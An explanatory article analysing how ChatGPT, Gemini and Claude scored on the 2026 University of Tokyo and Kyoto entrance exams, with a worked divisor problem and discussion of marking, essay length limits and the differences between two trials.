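Applicants had 150 minutes for six questions. Several cram schools, including Sundai and Z-kai, judged the mathematics exam the hardest since the 2000s, according to Academic Jobs' *Tokyo University 2026前期 Secondary Science Math Deemed Historically Hardest Level* (2026). The article also gives approximate times for most of the questions and ratings by University of Tokyo students at another school, Carpe Diem.

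| Question | Topic | Rating (A easiest, D hardest) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trigonometric functions and calculus | B | 40 minutes |
| 2 | Probability that chosen points form a triangle | A | – |
| 3 | Path of a moving point | D | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Tangents to a cubic curve | D | 35 minutes |
| 5 | Complex numbers and regions of the plane | C | 35 minutes |
| 6 | Divisors of a whole number | D | 60 minutes |

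The difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, because the same article later rates questions 3 and 4 as easier. The times are a better guide. Applicants had 150 minutes, but the times add up to 200 minutes even without question 2, and the cram school Flystone estimated 225 minutes for the whole paper.

Fumihiko Kimura (2026), who teaches mathematics at Kawaijuku, gives a more measured assessment in *2026大学入試分析 数学*. He agrees that the science paper was harder than in 2025 but found the first part of every question approachable. He thinks the university wanted fewer applicants to hand in blank pages. He recommends questions 2 and 4 for picking up marks, although Carpe Diem's students put question 4 in the hardest group. There is little dispute that the second part of question 6 was hard. Kimura calls it very difficult and doubts that applicants could solve it in the time allowed.

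Most applicants therefore had to choose which parts to answer, and could do the early parts of several questions, finish one or two, and leave the rest. Academic Jobs gives a predicted passing level of around 60 of the 120 points and describes two complete solutions as an excellent result. These are forecasts and applicants' accounts, but they fit the steep fall in the science track's passing minimums that year.

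An applicant can do very well on such an exam while skipping the hardest parts, but full marks require a complete answer to every part, including the second part of question 6.

### What does a full-mark answer contain?

Question 6 is the best example, because it needs almost no advanced mathematics. It concerns the divisors of a positive whole number n, meaning the whole numbers that divide it exactly. Here f(n) is the number of divisors that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and g(n) is the number that leave a remainder of 2. For example, the divisors of 10 are 1, 2, 5 and 10. Of these, 1 and 10 leave a remainder of 1, and 2 and 5 leave a remainder of 2, so f(10) and g(10) are both 2.

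Academic Jobs connects the question with the number 2800, and counting its divisors is probably the easy opening part. An applicant could list them all, but there is a quicker way that also helps with harder problems. Start by splitting 2800 into primes:

**2800 = 2⁴ × 5² × 7**

Every divisor is a product of up to four 2s, up to two 5s and at most one 7. When divided by 3, 2 and 5 leave remainder 2, and 7 leaves remainder 1. Multiplying by 7 therefore doesn't change a number's remainder. Multiplying by 2 or 5 switches it between 1 and 2, because 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves remainder 1. So a divisor leaves remainder 1 if it contains an even number of 2s and 5s in total, and remainder 2 if that number is odd.

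There are three ways to take an even number of 2s (none, two or four) and two ways to take an odd number. There are two even choices and one odd choice for the 5s. The total number of 2s and 5s is even in 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 cases and odd in 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 cases. The 7 can be included or left out, which doubles both counts, so f(2800) = 16 and g(2800) = 14.

So far the answer is a pair of numbers, which a marker could check quickly. A harder problem about the same two counts, written in the exam's style but not taken from its second part, shows what else the written exam requires. Suppose we know only that g(n) = 14. What values can f(n) take?

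The number 2800 shows that 16 is possible. Finding the other values, and proving that there are no more, takes four steps.

The first step is to set up the general case. Any factor of 3 in n can be ignored, because a divisor that contains it leaves remainder 0. Let s be the number of divisors of n, including 1, whose prime factors all leave remainder 1 (such as 7 or 13). Let t be the same count for primes that leave remainder 2 (such as 2, 5 or 11). Then f(n) + g(n) = s × t. For 2800, s = 2 and t = 5 × 3 = 15.

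**Step 2 covers the case where some remainder-2 prime appears an odd number of times in n.** If it appears three times, for example, a divisor can contain it 0, 1, 2 or 3 times, so half of the choices are even and half are odd. The same is true for any odd number of appearances. Whatever is chosen for the other primes, half of the divisors leave remainder 1 and half leave remainder 2, so f(n) = 14.

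**Step 3: every remainder-2 prime appears an even number of times.** For each such prime there is now exactly one more even choice than odd. This surplus of one survives when primes are combined. If one prime has E even and O odd choices and another has E′ and O′, then the surplus of even totals over odd totals is

**(EE′ + OO′) − (EO′ + OE′) = (E − O)(E′ − O′)**

which is 1 × 1 = 1. The argument extends to any number of primes. The t choices therefore split into (t + 1)/2 even and (t − 1)/2 odd, which gives

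**g(n) = s(t − 1)/2 and f(n) = g(n) + s**

Since g(n) = 14, s(t − 1) = 28. In this case t is odd, so t − 1 is even and must be 2, 4, 14 or 28. The matching values of s are 14, 7, 2 and 1, and f(n) is 28, 21, 16 or 15.

**Step 4: Showing that each remaining value occurs.** Steps 2 and 3 only rule values out, so for each remaining value, the solver must now give a number that produces it.

| f(n) | A number n with g(n) = 14 |
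|---|---|
| 14 | 2²⁷ |
| 15 | 2²⁸ |
| 16 | 2¹⁴ × 7 (or 2800) |
| 21 | 2⁴ × 7⁶ |
| 28 | 2² × 7¹³ |

The complete answer is 14, 15, 16, 21 and 28.

Someone could find the same five numbers by trying examples and spotting the pattern, but would lose many of the marks. A solution that omits step 2 misses the value 14. If it doesn't explain the surplus in step 3, the main formula is only a guess, and without step 4 it hasn't shown that every value actually occurs.

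Examiners at other universities also look beyond the final answer. Hirosaki University's *令和8年度 一般選抜・前期日程 数学② 解答例* (2026), a set of sample answers for the national university's mathematics exam, includes a note that markers gave weight to the working and the logic of the explanation. Even a professional can be unsure how much explanation is enough. Kimura discusses a Kagoshima University question that required a proof that a certain number exists. He suspects that "obvious from the graph" would not have been accepted, but he does not know how much explanation the markers required.

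### What changed between 38 and 120?

The teachers who marked both years' answers attributed much of the difference to the written arguments. According to Asia Business Daily, the model got less than half the marks in 2025 because its explanations contained mistakes and lacked detail. In 2026 the teachers called its reasoning on the science mathematics paper extremely sophisticated and found its answers much closer to model solutions.

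Nagase's staff formed a similar view when they marked three models' answers to the same papers for the Toshin trial. Nagase said the models now explained their reasoning accurately in their written answers, as well as reaching correct results. The two cram schools used different marking rules but noticed the same strength, so Kawaijuku's preferences alone are unlikely to explain the finding.

The teachers' comments don't show how much of the gain came from solving more problems and how much from explaining the solutions better. A model could lose marks for weak writing if it found the five values above but justified them in only three lines, or for weak mathematics if it missed a case. The older model scored only 38 points in 2025, so it probably had both problems. A better prompt from LifePrompt could also have improved the written answers, but it could not have supplied an idea that the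 model failed to find, and a missing idea would have lost marks in several places on this exam.

The rise is more impressive because the 2026 paper was harder than the one on which the older model scored 38. The older model would probably have scored lower on the 2026 paper.

ChatGPT's full marks in Kyoto's science mathematics support the same conclusion. Question 3, which Kimura singles out as especially hard, asked applicants to prove that a given number was the largest for which a certain power divides every coefficient of an algebraic expression. Kimura's solution looks at one coefficient to prove that no larger number works. It then uses induction, which proves a statement for one case and shows that each case implies the next, to prove that the given number does. Since the question supplied the number, ChatGPT could earn marks only for its proof.

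### How does a reasoning model produce a proof?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If it begins the solution immediately, it can start with a poor method and continue with it. A reasoning model such as GPT-5.2 Thinking produces a long stretch of working, most of which the user never sees, before writing the answer.

ChatGPT can experiment in its working. On the divisor problem, a model could begin with small powers of 2. The number 2 has one divisor of each kind, 4 has two and one, 8 has two and two, and 16 has three and two. The counts are equal when the exponent is odd and differ by one when it is even, which suggests the split between steps 2 and 3. The model can then look for a proof, test it on 2800 and go back if the counts don't match. The answer the teacher marks can leave out the failed attempts.

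Developers encourage this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat the kinds of steps that earned a reward. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check many final answers. But rewarding only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and faulty arguments that reach the right number. OpenAI did not explain in its announcements of GPT-5.2 how it trained the model to write complete proofs, so the technical cause of the improvement the teachers noticed is unconfirmed.

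A model also needs a very low error rate to complete long solutions correctly. If a full set of answers takes 100 steps and one wrong step spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish without a mistake in about 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, it would do so in about 90 percent. Real solutions are more forgiving because a model can catch its own errors, but a small gain in accuracy per step can still greatly improve its chance of full marks.

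OpenAI emphasised this kind of reliability when it released the model. Its *GPT‑5.2 による科学と数学の前進* (2025), published in English as *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2*, describes strong mathematical reasoning as the ability to follow many steps of logic, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that build up. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, which was a record at the time. In that test, the model could run Python code and used its highest reasoning setting, whereas LifePrompt's settings are unknown.

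A model that solves two-fifths of such problems has far more mathematical knowledge than the Tokyo exam requires, since the exam keeps to the high school syllabus. The benchmark result makes the full marks less surprising but does not fully predict them, because FrontierMath checks only final answers, while Kawaijuku's teachers read the arguments.

OpenAI also describes a case in which GPT-5.2 Pro, the more expensive version that LifePrompt did not test, had to write a proof. Researchers asked it whether collecting more data reliably improves a standard statistical estimate, which was an open question for data that follow a bell curve with a known average and an unknown spread. The model proved that it does in this case, without being given an outline, and the researchers and outside experts checked the proof.

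The company adds that even its best models can make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions. Examiners look for such assumptions in proofs, but Kawaijuku's teachers deducted no points for them on the science mathematics paper. By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems in mathematics.

### How could a model that writes text answer a drawing question?

One question in the Toshin trial required applicants to draw a figure on the plane, which makes the perfect score puzzling. According to Nagase, Anthropic's Claude worked out the formulas needed for the figure but could not draw it.

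The release does not identify the exam paper, but the question comes up in a paragraph about mathematics. All three models in that trial, including Claude, got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper. If Claude lost marks for the missing figure, the question must have been on the science paper. Questions 3 and 5 are the most likely, since one is about the path of a moving point and the other is about regions of the plane.

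So ChatGPT very probably faced a drawing question in the LifePrompt test too, and Kawaijuku still gave it 120 out of 120. If LifePrompt let the model run code, it could have plotted the figure with a few lines of Python. Otherwise, the teachers presumably accepted a description in words and formulas.

A written description can contain everything a sketch would show. In one question covered by Hirosaki University's sample answers, applicants had to draw the graph of a function. The published derivatives and crossing points fit (log x)² − 2 log x. Instead of printing the graph, the university tells readers to draw it with attention to its rises and falls, its crossings of the horizontal axis and its limits. One sentence can describe all of this: the curve comes down from unlimited height near x = 0, crosses the axis at x = 1, reaches its lowest point of −1 at x ≈ 2.72, crosses again at x ≈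 7.39 and then keeps rising.

To describe a region, the model would need to give the equations of the boundary lines or curves, the points where they meet, which side the region is on and whether it includes the boundary. A reader could draw the figure from that information, so a teacher could reasonably judge the mathematics complete.

The university's own examiners might have been stricter, because the instruction was to draw and a human applicant who handed in only a description would risk losing marks. Nagase's staff seem to have taken this stricter view with Claude, though their release does not give the size of the deduction.

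The effect on ChatGPT's total would be small either way. The six questions are worth 120 points in total, an average of 20 each, and the drawing would be only part of one question. Even if the examiners had given no points for a 20-point question, ChatGPT would have scored about 484 points, 30 more than the highest-scoring admitted applicant.

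## Why did ChatGPT earn only a quarter of the marks in world history?

Kawaijuku's teachers gave ChatGPT full marks in mathematics and 25 percent in world history. They judged that it had "knowledge but weak logical connections", according to Asia Business Daily. Weak argument probably explains part of the result, but the mark is so low that something else probably contributed, most likely the limit on answer length.

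### What is on the paper?

Applicants have about 75 minutes for the world history paper, which normally consists of a long essay, a set of shorter written answers, and a list of short factual questions.

The University of Tokyo publishes a statement of what its examiners intended, and the one for a recent world history exam from before 2026, *「地理歴史（世界史）」の出題の意図*, shows what each question requires.

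| Question | Subject | What applicants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1964 speech by U Thant, then head of the United Nations, at the founding of its trade and development conference | Describe what happened to newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, then explain how the gap between rich and poor countries arose and how people tried to close it |
| 2 | Books in history | Show how the making and survival of certain books reflected the history of religions and peoples, and how states used books for social control |
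| 3 | Conquest, rule and resistance | Name ten states, institutions, people and so on |

Question 3 tested factual recall. Its answers included Goguryeo (an ancient Korean kingdom), Ivan III of Russia and the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

The first part of Question 1 gave applicants four terms to use in their answer, and the university describes these terms as a guide. It wanted applicants to show, with concrete cases from the 1960s, that independence had led to a troubled history in many countries. Defining the terms would not have been enough, because applicants had to work out how each one related to that claim.

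The essay's short length is the other difficulty. The long essay has often run to about 600 Japanese characters, or roughly 250 English words, and the U Thant question split the task into two shorter pieces. A good student knows more than will fit, so part of the test is choosing what to leave out.

### What is a weak logical connection?

Asia Business Daily reports the teachers' verdict but quotes nothing from ChatGPT's essay. To illustrate what the teachers meant, here are two invented answers to the second part of the U Thant question, which is about the gap between rich and poor countries.

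The first answer goes like this. Many countries in Asia and Africa became independent after the Second World War. They exported crops and minerals, while rich countries exported manufactured goods, and the income gap between the two groups was large. In 1964 the United Nations held a conference on trade and development.

Every sentence in it is true, but it doesn't explain anything. The reader can't tell whether the exports caused the gap, or why the conference took place in 1964 rather than in 1950.

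The second answer uses almost the same facts. Colonial rule had pushed Asian and African economies into exporting a few crops and minerals. After independence, the new countries still depended on selling cheap raw materials and buying expensive manufactured goods, and they fell further behind. By the 1960s there were enough of them in the United Nations to act together, and they pressed for a conference that might win them better terms of trade.

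Here each sentence gives the reason for the next. The university asked for this when it said applicants should add historical substance to U Thant's remarks while explaining the structure of the world economy.

ChatGPT's other results support the teachers' view that it did not lack knowledge. All the marks Kyodo News reported for it on the Common Test were 90 percent or higher. That exam tests knowledge and careful reading, but not the ability to build an argument.

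ChatGPT's usual style may also have lowered its score. When asked about history, it tends to cover many points briefly, often as a list. This suits a user who wants an overview, but when ChatGPT has to fit those points into a few hundred characters of continuous prose, the result is something like the first answer above.

### How little did the essays earn?

The short factual questions make the low mark even stranger. GPT-5.2 very probably knew most of the answers, since such facts appear in many books and web pages. The more marks it earned on those questions, the fewer of its total came from the essays.

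If world history carries 60 points, ChatGPT earned 15. The university doesn't publish how many points each short question carries, so the table shows three possible values, assuming that the 2026 paper again had ten short questions and that ChatGPT got them all right.

| Points per short question | Earned on short questions | Left for the essays | Score rate on the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
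| 1.5 | 15 | 0 of 45 | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | – | impossible |

Even if ChatGPT got only eight of the other questions right, at one point each, the teachers gave its essays only 7 points out of 50, or 14 percent.

Weak argument alone probably doesn't explain such a low score. Cram schools usually mark history essays by giving points for each relevant fact or step, so an essay like the first invented answer would lose many marks, but not nearly all of them. ChatGPT may have chosen irrelevant facts, Kawaijuku may have given marks only for complete explanations, or the essays may have lost marks for a reason unrelated to history.

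### Did ChatGPT write too much?

Asia Business Daily mentions the deductions for overlong answers straight after the world history result, though it doesn't say which papers they were on.

Length errors are likely in world history because Tokyo normally limits its history essays by lines on the answer sheet. If LifePrompt didn't supply the sheet, ChatGPT had to write without being shown how long a line was. At 30 characters per line, for example, a 12-line limit is 360 characters. A model using 40 characters per line, a common setting in Japanese word processors, would aim for 480, a third too many.

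Even a character limit is awkward for a language model, because it handles text in chunks called tokens, and a token can be one Japanese character, several characters or part of one. The model has no running count of characters as it writes. A reasoning model can draft an answer, number the characters in its hidden working and then cut the draft, and a model that can run code can count them exactly. But either model has to do this for every answer on the exam without being reminded.

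If an answer exceeds the length limit, the marker could take off a point or two, ignore everything after the limit, or give the answer no marks at all. Ignoring the excess would often remove the conclusion and perhaps one of the required terms. Giving no marks would produce the pattern in the table above, where the short answers get full marks and the essays get almost none.

So length could explain the size of the loss, which weak argument can't easily do alone. But the teachers also criticised the reasoning, so length probably wasn't the only problem. It seems most likely that the essays lost many of their marks for loose argument and some of the rest for exceeding the length limit.

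GPT-5.2 could have done very poorly in world history again in the Toshin trial, even though Nagase gave the models every limit in characters. It scored at least 80 percent on the humanities papers, but its estimated written score in the LifePrompt test was 79 percent even with the bad world history mark. A better clue is that Nagase's release discusses the models' weaknesses without mentioning world history, where a mark of 25 percent would have been an obvious weakness to report.

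### Could the images, the marking or bad luck explain it?

Google's Gemini earned 80 percent on the same paper in the LifePrompt test, so the task was not beyond language models in early 2026. An impossibly strict marking scheme is also a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered Gemini's score too. The scheme could still have contained one harsh rule, such as no marks for an overlong answer, that affected ChatGPT but not Gemini.

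Misread images are also an unlikely cause. LifePrompt used images for the other papers too, and ChatGPT read the mathematics papers well enough to get everything right. A world history paper is mostly ordinary printed text. If ChatGPT had misread the essay question, it would probably have written about the wrong thing, but the teachers criticized how it connected its knowledge.

Luck is harder to judge, because the marks in world history depend on a handful of long answers. A model that writes a good answer four times out of five, and a worthless one otherwise, would fairly often fail one or two of five 10-point essays. It would fail all five only about once in 3,000 attempts if the failures were independent.

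But the failures may well have been connected. If ChatGPT answered the whole paper in one go, a single mistake at the start, such as misjudging the length of a line or choosing to write in outline form, would have spoiled every essay. Another attempt might avoid that mistake. So the 25 percent mark, even if fair for these answers, could be a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 usually does in world history.

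LifePrompt could test this by running the paper ten times with the length limits stated in characters. If the marks stayed near 25 percent, weak argument would be the main cause. If they rose to 70 or 80 percent, that would suggest the limits or chance had lowered the original mark.

### What did it cost in points?

With a world history mark like Gemini's, ChatGPT would have scored about 485 in the humanities exam. Even with zero in world history, it would have scored 437, three points more than the best admitted applicant.

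These figures hold only if LifePrompt counted world history in the total, and the press reports don't say which two history and geography papers it used. If it used Japanese history and geography, the world history mark didn't lower ChatGPT's total, and ChatGPT must have lost the missing marks on other papers. It would then have earned about 158 of the 240 points for Japanese and those two papers, or 66 percent. That is plausible for a model that reportedly did badly in both Japanese and history, so the total isn't enough to tell which papers LifePrompt counted.

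### How weak were Japanese and Japanese history?

Asia Business Daily reports that ChatGPT struggled with Tokyo's Japanese language and history papers. The only score it gives for them is the 25 percent in world history, but the totals allow some estimates of the others.

The science track is simpler because Japanese is its only paper of this kind. ChatGPT earned roughly 61 of the 80 points on that paper, or 76 percent. The 19 points it lost were nearly half of the written marks it lost on the track, although the paper carries less than a fifth of the written marks available.

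If LifePrompt counted world history in the humanities-track score, ChatGPT earned about 143 of the 180 points for Japanese and the other history or geography paper combined, so a low mark in one would mean a high mark in the other.

| If ChatGPT's score in Japanese was | It earned this many of 120 points | And this many of 60 on the other paper |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84 | 59 |
| 76% (as on the science track) | 91 | 52 |
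| 80% | 96 | 47 |
| 85% | 102 | 41 |
| 90% | 108 | 35 |

If ChatGPT did as poorly in Japanese here as on the science track, it did very well on the other paper. That paper may have been geography, in which case we can't infer anything about Japanese history from the total. If it was Japanese history, ChatGPT almost certainly did better than in world history, because even with full marks in Japanese it would have scored at least 23 points, or 38 percent, on the other paper.

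ChatGPT "struggled" in these subjects compared with its own marks in mathematics, but probably not compared with human applicants. It scored 143 points out of 180, or 79 percent, while the best admitted humanities applicant averaged only about 75 percent across the written papers.

The Japanese paper shares some of world history's difficulties. Nearly every answer is a short explanation of a passage, so the writer has to find the main point and state it in little space. The paper is also harder to read, because the text runs vertically and the classical Chinese passages have tiny marks beside the characters that show Japanese readers the order in which to read the words. A model that overlooked one of these marks in an image could misread a sentence. But layout can't be the whole problem, because ChatGPT got 90 percent in Japanese on the Common Test, which is also printed vertically and includes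 classical Chinese.

### Summarising a source instead of explaining it

Nagase found a more specific weakness in Japanese history. Tokyo's Japanese history questions supply historical sources and ask about the period they come from. To earn the marks, applicants have to restate what the sources describe in historians' terms, but the three models in the Toshin trial tended only to summarise the sources. In the headline of its release, Nagase named historical sources and geometric figures as barriers that AI still faced.

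A well-known document shows the difference, although it is not from the 2026 exam. In 914 the official Miyoshi no Kiyoyuki wrote to the emperor about a township in western Japan. The township had about 1,900 men liable for tax in the 760s, nine by 893 and none in 911.

An accurate summary would be that the number of taxpayers in the township fell from 1,900 to zero over a century and a half. Anyone who can read the document could write that without having studied the period.

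A historian would explain that the township had not really emptied. People had fled or registered falsely to avoid tax, so the household registers no longer matched the population. The state had relied on those registers to tax individuals under the ritsuryō system, the legal code it had adopted from China. In the tenth century it moved to taxing land instead and made provincial governors responsible for collecting the revenue. None of this is in the figures, so applicants have to recognise which development the source illustrates and supply the vocabulary themselves.

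GPT-5.2 can surely supply the term "ritsuryō system" and the dates when Asian and African countries became independent. In both subjects, applicants earn marks by recognising which knowledge the question calls for. But the tendency to summarise can't explain why ChatGPT did so much worse than Gemini in world history, because Nagase observed it in all three companies' models.

ChatGPT's paraphrasing may also be easy to reduce. Nagase wanted to measure the models' unaided ability and gave them nothing to prepare with. A user could tell the model in the prompt to use the textbook's terms instead of paraphrasing the sources, as a teacher would tell a student.

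## How did Gemini and Claude do, and did a second test agree?

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also beat the best admitted applicant on Tokyo's science track, with 496 out of 550, and outscored ChatGPT on the humanities track. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed every category but probably did not beat the best applicants. In the Toshin test, which used newer versions of Gemini and Claude on the same Tokyo exam papers, Claude came first and OpenAI's model came third.

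Kyodo News and Asia News Network report only ChatGPT's totals from the LifePrompt test. Asia Business Daily's account of the Nikkei report has the most detail on Gemini and Claude, but it gives only one total for Gemini and none for Claude. Its other statements limit what the missing totals could be.

| LifePrompt test | ChatGPT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo science (of 550) | 503 | 496 | above about 346 |
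| Tokyo humanities (of 550) | 452 | above 452 | above about 330 |
| Kyoto Medicine (of 1,275) | 1,176 | not reported | above 876 |
| Papers with full marks | four in mathematics, Kyoto chemistry | three in mathematics | Tokyo physics |
| Tokyo world history | 25% | 80% | not reported |
| Tokyo Japanese history | not reported | 70% | above 70% |

Claude's lower limits are the passing minimums for the hardest category or faculty in each row.

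### How close was Gemini to ChatGPT?

Gemini finished seven points behind ChatGPT on the science track, and nearly all of that gap probably came from the Common Test in January. Gemini averaged 91.4 percent on that exam, against ChatGPT's 96.9. (The average human candidate scored an estimated 58.1 percent in the 15 most popular subjects, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*.) If LifePrompt scaled Gemini's average in the way it seems to have scaled ChatGPT's, Gemini took 100.54 of the 110 Common Test points into its Tokyo total. Only one whole number of written marks then fits a total of 496 and a fraction:

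**496.54 = 396 (written papers, of 440) + 100.54 (Common Test, of 110)**

The same method gives ChatGPT 397 written marks, so the two models were probably one point apart on the papers that Kawaijuku's teachers marked.

Gemini came out ahead on the humanities track, according to Asia Business Daily, which doesn't give its total. The only published figure is 460, in Academic Jobs' *ChatGPT Outperforms Humans on UTokyo Entrance Exams*. That article is a poor source because it gives no origin for the number and describes Gemini as having "lagged slightly", although 460 is higher than ChatGPT's 452.

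Gemini's total of 460 is still plausible. If LifePrompt counted the world history paper, Gemini's 80 percent earned it 33 more points than ChatGPT's 25 percent. Gemini scored six points lower than ChatGPT on the Common Test, so these two results together would put it 27 points ahead. A total of 460 puts it only about eight ahead, so it would have scored about 19 points less than ChatGPT across Japanese, English, mathematics and the other history or geography paper. A gap of that size is plausible because Gemini got only 70 percent in Japanese history.

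ChatGPT's total was above the 434 scored by the best admitted humanities applicant, so any total higher than ChatGPT's was too, even without the 460. Models from two companies therefore beat the best applicants on both Tokyo tracks.

Gemini's results at Kyoto are less clear. Asia Business Daily credits only OpenAI with the top score in every faculty at both universities, and it describes Gemini's results as top-level only at Tokyo, so Gemini may have missed the top score in at least one Kyoto faculty. Its weaker Common Test result would have lowered its total more at Kyoto than at Tokyo. In Kyoto's Law faculty, where that test counts for 285 points, the gap between the two models' January averages is worth about 16 points, compared with six at Tokyo. ChatGPT beat the best Law applicant by about 36 points (771 against 734.91), so Gemini would have fallen behind that applicant if its written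 marks were more than about 20 points below ChatGPT's.

### Did Claude beat the best applicants too?

Some outlets report that all three models beat every human applicant. GizChina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) says this, but later says only that Claude exceeded the passing thresholds. That is a much weaker claim, because someone can pass Science III with about 107 points fewer than the highest-scoring person admitted.

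Asia Business Daily's version is more careful and more likely to be right. It says that OpenAI's and Google's models beat the top Science III score, and that Anthropic's model cleared the passing line everywhere, including Science III and Kyoto Medicine. If Claude had also beaten 453, Nikkei's story would have been even better, and a summary of it would probably have mentioned that. The confusion may come from a Nikkei line that Asia Business Daily quotes, "all AIs performed at the top candidate level", which a hasty reader could take to mean that all of them came top.

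Claude's science total was therefore probably between 346 and 453. That range runs from the lowest passing score in Science III, the country's hardest admissions category, to the top applicant's score.

Asia Business Daily lists perfect scores on mathematics papers for OpenAI's and Google's models but none for Anthropic's Claude. If the list is complete, Claude lost marks on all four mathematics papers, including Tokyo's unusually hard paper for science applicants, which carries 120 points.

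It does report a perfect score for Claude in "the Department of Physics at the University of Tokyo", but that can't be correct as written, because Tokyo doesn't examine applicants by department. The phrase is almost certainly a mistranslation of Tokyo's physics exam. GizChina uses the same wording, but it seems to have taken it from the same translation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Read that way, Claude did better than ChatGPT in physics, where ChatGPT scored over 90 percent but not full marks. Claude also had the highest mark of the three in Japanese history.

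Nikkei attributed such differences to each model having its own strengths, depending on its training data and design. That may be right, but one mark per paper is weak evidence for it. Higashida, in *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes*, ran into this problem at Osaka University when testing how well language models could write increasingly complex code. On a single attempt, three Claude models of different sizes seemed to rank clearly by ability. After five attempts each, the differences disappeared. A history paper with a handful of long answers could easily produce the same kind of false difference.

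### What did Toshin do differently?

Nagase, Toshin's parent company, published its results on 3 March 2026, eight weeks before LifePrompt did. Nagase's staff tested three models on 25 and 26 February, as soon as each day's exams finished.

| | LifePrompt test | Toshin test |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Common Test, Tokyo and Kyoto | Tokyo's second-stage exam only |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2, version not stated |
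| Google's model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic's model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Questions supplied as | images | typed text, with images of figures and tables |
| Length limits | method not reported | always in characters, at 30 per line |
| Marking of written answers | Kawaijuku's teachers | Toshin's own staff |

Nagase says the models had no "prior learning", which can only mean that Toshin gave them no practice questions or coaching for the exam.

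Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all earned at least 80 percent of the written marks on both tracks, and ranked in that order on each. Claude had the highest score, close to 90 percent. Nagase's release gives no exact totals, so the gaps between the three could be anything from a point or two to more than 40 points.

The models took one or two minutes on each history paper and less than 20 minutes on mathematics. Nagase complained that in history the models merely summarised the sources. They may have spent too little time working out what the examiners wanted, though this explanation isn't in the release.

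Nagase compares these scores with a usual passing minimum of around 60 percent of the combined total. That is low for Science III, where the minimum in the University of Tokyo's 2025 results was 67 percent. Nagase also compares scores on the written papers alone with a total that includes the Common Test. Neither problem changes the conclusion, because 80 percent of the written marks is 352 points, which is above the 2026 minimum for Science III even without any Common Test points.

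Toshin chose its models partly because they were likely to do well. It said it left out DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because the latest version dated from December 2025 and DeepSeek had scored poorly in a trial run that year. GPT-5.2 also came out in December 2025, so the poor trial score was probably the main reason. The 80 percent scores therefore come from three of the strongest models of the time, and a weaker model might have failed.

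### Why did Claude go from last to first?

The change in order between ChatGPT and Gemini is smaller than it looks. ChatGPT led on LifePrompt's science total because of the Common Test, which Toshin left out. In LifePrompt's results, the two scored about the same on the written science papers, and Gemini was already ahead on the humanities track.

Claude seems to have done better in Toshin's test than in LifePrompt's. If LifePrompt's Claude scored below 453 overall and had about 100 points from the Common Test, it earned at most about 353 on the written science papers, or 80 percent. Toshin's Claude scored close to 90 percent. If that was on the science track, which the release doesn't make clear, the gain was around 35 points.

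The most likely reason is that it was a different model. Anthropic and Google, which finished above OpenAI in the Toshin test, had entered models released in February, while OpenAI's entry was still its December model.

Toshin's typed questions may have mattered too, because language models are still much less dependable with pictures than with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more thinking time helped far less with perception than with text. Typed questions would have helped Claude most if Opus 4.5 was worse than its rivals at reading exam pages, but nobody has published a comparison that would show whether it was.

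More generous marking is a weaker explanation. One team marked all three models in each test, so leniency towards all of them would raise every score without changing the order. GPT-5.2's marks also fell slightly in science and rose in humanities, which doesn't look like generous marking throughout. On the Toshin science papers, Claude scored less than 90 percent and GPT-5.2 finished below it, so GPT-5.2 earned fewer than 396 marks, compared with the 397 implied by LifePrompt's total. On the humanities papers it earned at least 352, up from about 346, possibly because Toshin gave every length limit in characters.

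Markers' priorities can still change the order. A team that takes off many points for a missing diagram will lower the score of a model that can't draw. Claude was the model that failed to produce a diagram for Toshin, but it still came first.

Another possibility is that Toshin used GPT-5.2 on a weaker setting. Nagase names the model only as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI offered in several versions. The choice between Thinking and the more expensive Pro would probably have made little difference, since they scored 92.4 and 93.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A setting that shortened the model's thinking could have lowered its scores more. But GPT-5.2 got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper, so it can't have been badly handicapped.

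Claude came first again in Jung's Korean trial, but it was a paid model compared with free ones, so the result is weak evidence that Claude is better at exams. Perplexity, one of the free services, answered 71 of the 74 questions correctly.

Luck may also explain some of the differences between the models' scores. If a model had an 85 percent chance of getting each of 40 questions right, at 11 points each, two attempts by the same model would differ by 35 points or more about one time in four. Real scores are probably steadier than this, and Claude came first on both of Toshin's tracks, although those wins aren't fully independent because both tracks include the same English paper. Neither LifePrompt nor Nagase reports running any paper more than once.

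Running Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 several times each on the same typed papers, with one team of markers, would show how much of the rise came from the new model.

### Did the testers have something to sell?

All the companies involved had a commercial interest in exam preparation or AI. Kawaijuku and Toshin make money by preparing students for these exams. Nagase, which runs Toshin, also sells AI-based practice courses, and about half of its release on the test is about its own products. One is a system that helps schools mark English compositions and short essays, which Nagase says more than 10,000 students and teachers used in the 2025 school year. LifePrompt sells AI to businesses. *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (Endo, 2025) describes LifePrompt's work as building AI agents for companies and organising their data so that AI can use it.

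Nagase and LifePrompt both benefit from high scores, which make AI look worth paying for. That incentive matters more in the Toshin test, because Nagase ran the models, wrote the marking scheme and marked the answers itself. LifePrompt had outside teachers do the marking. Nagase was open about the models' weaknesses, though.

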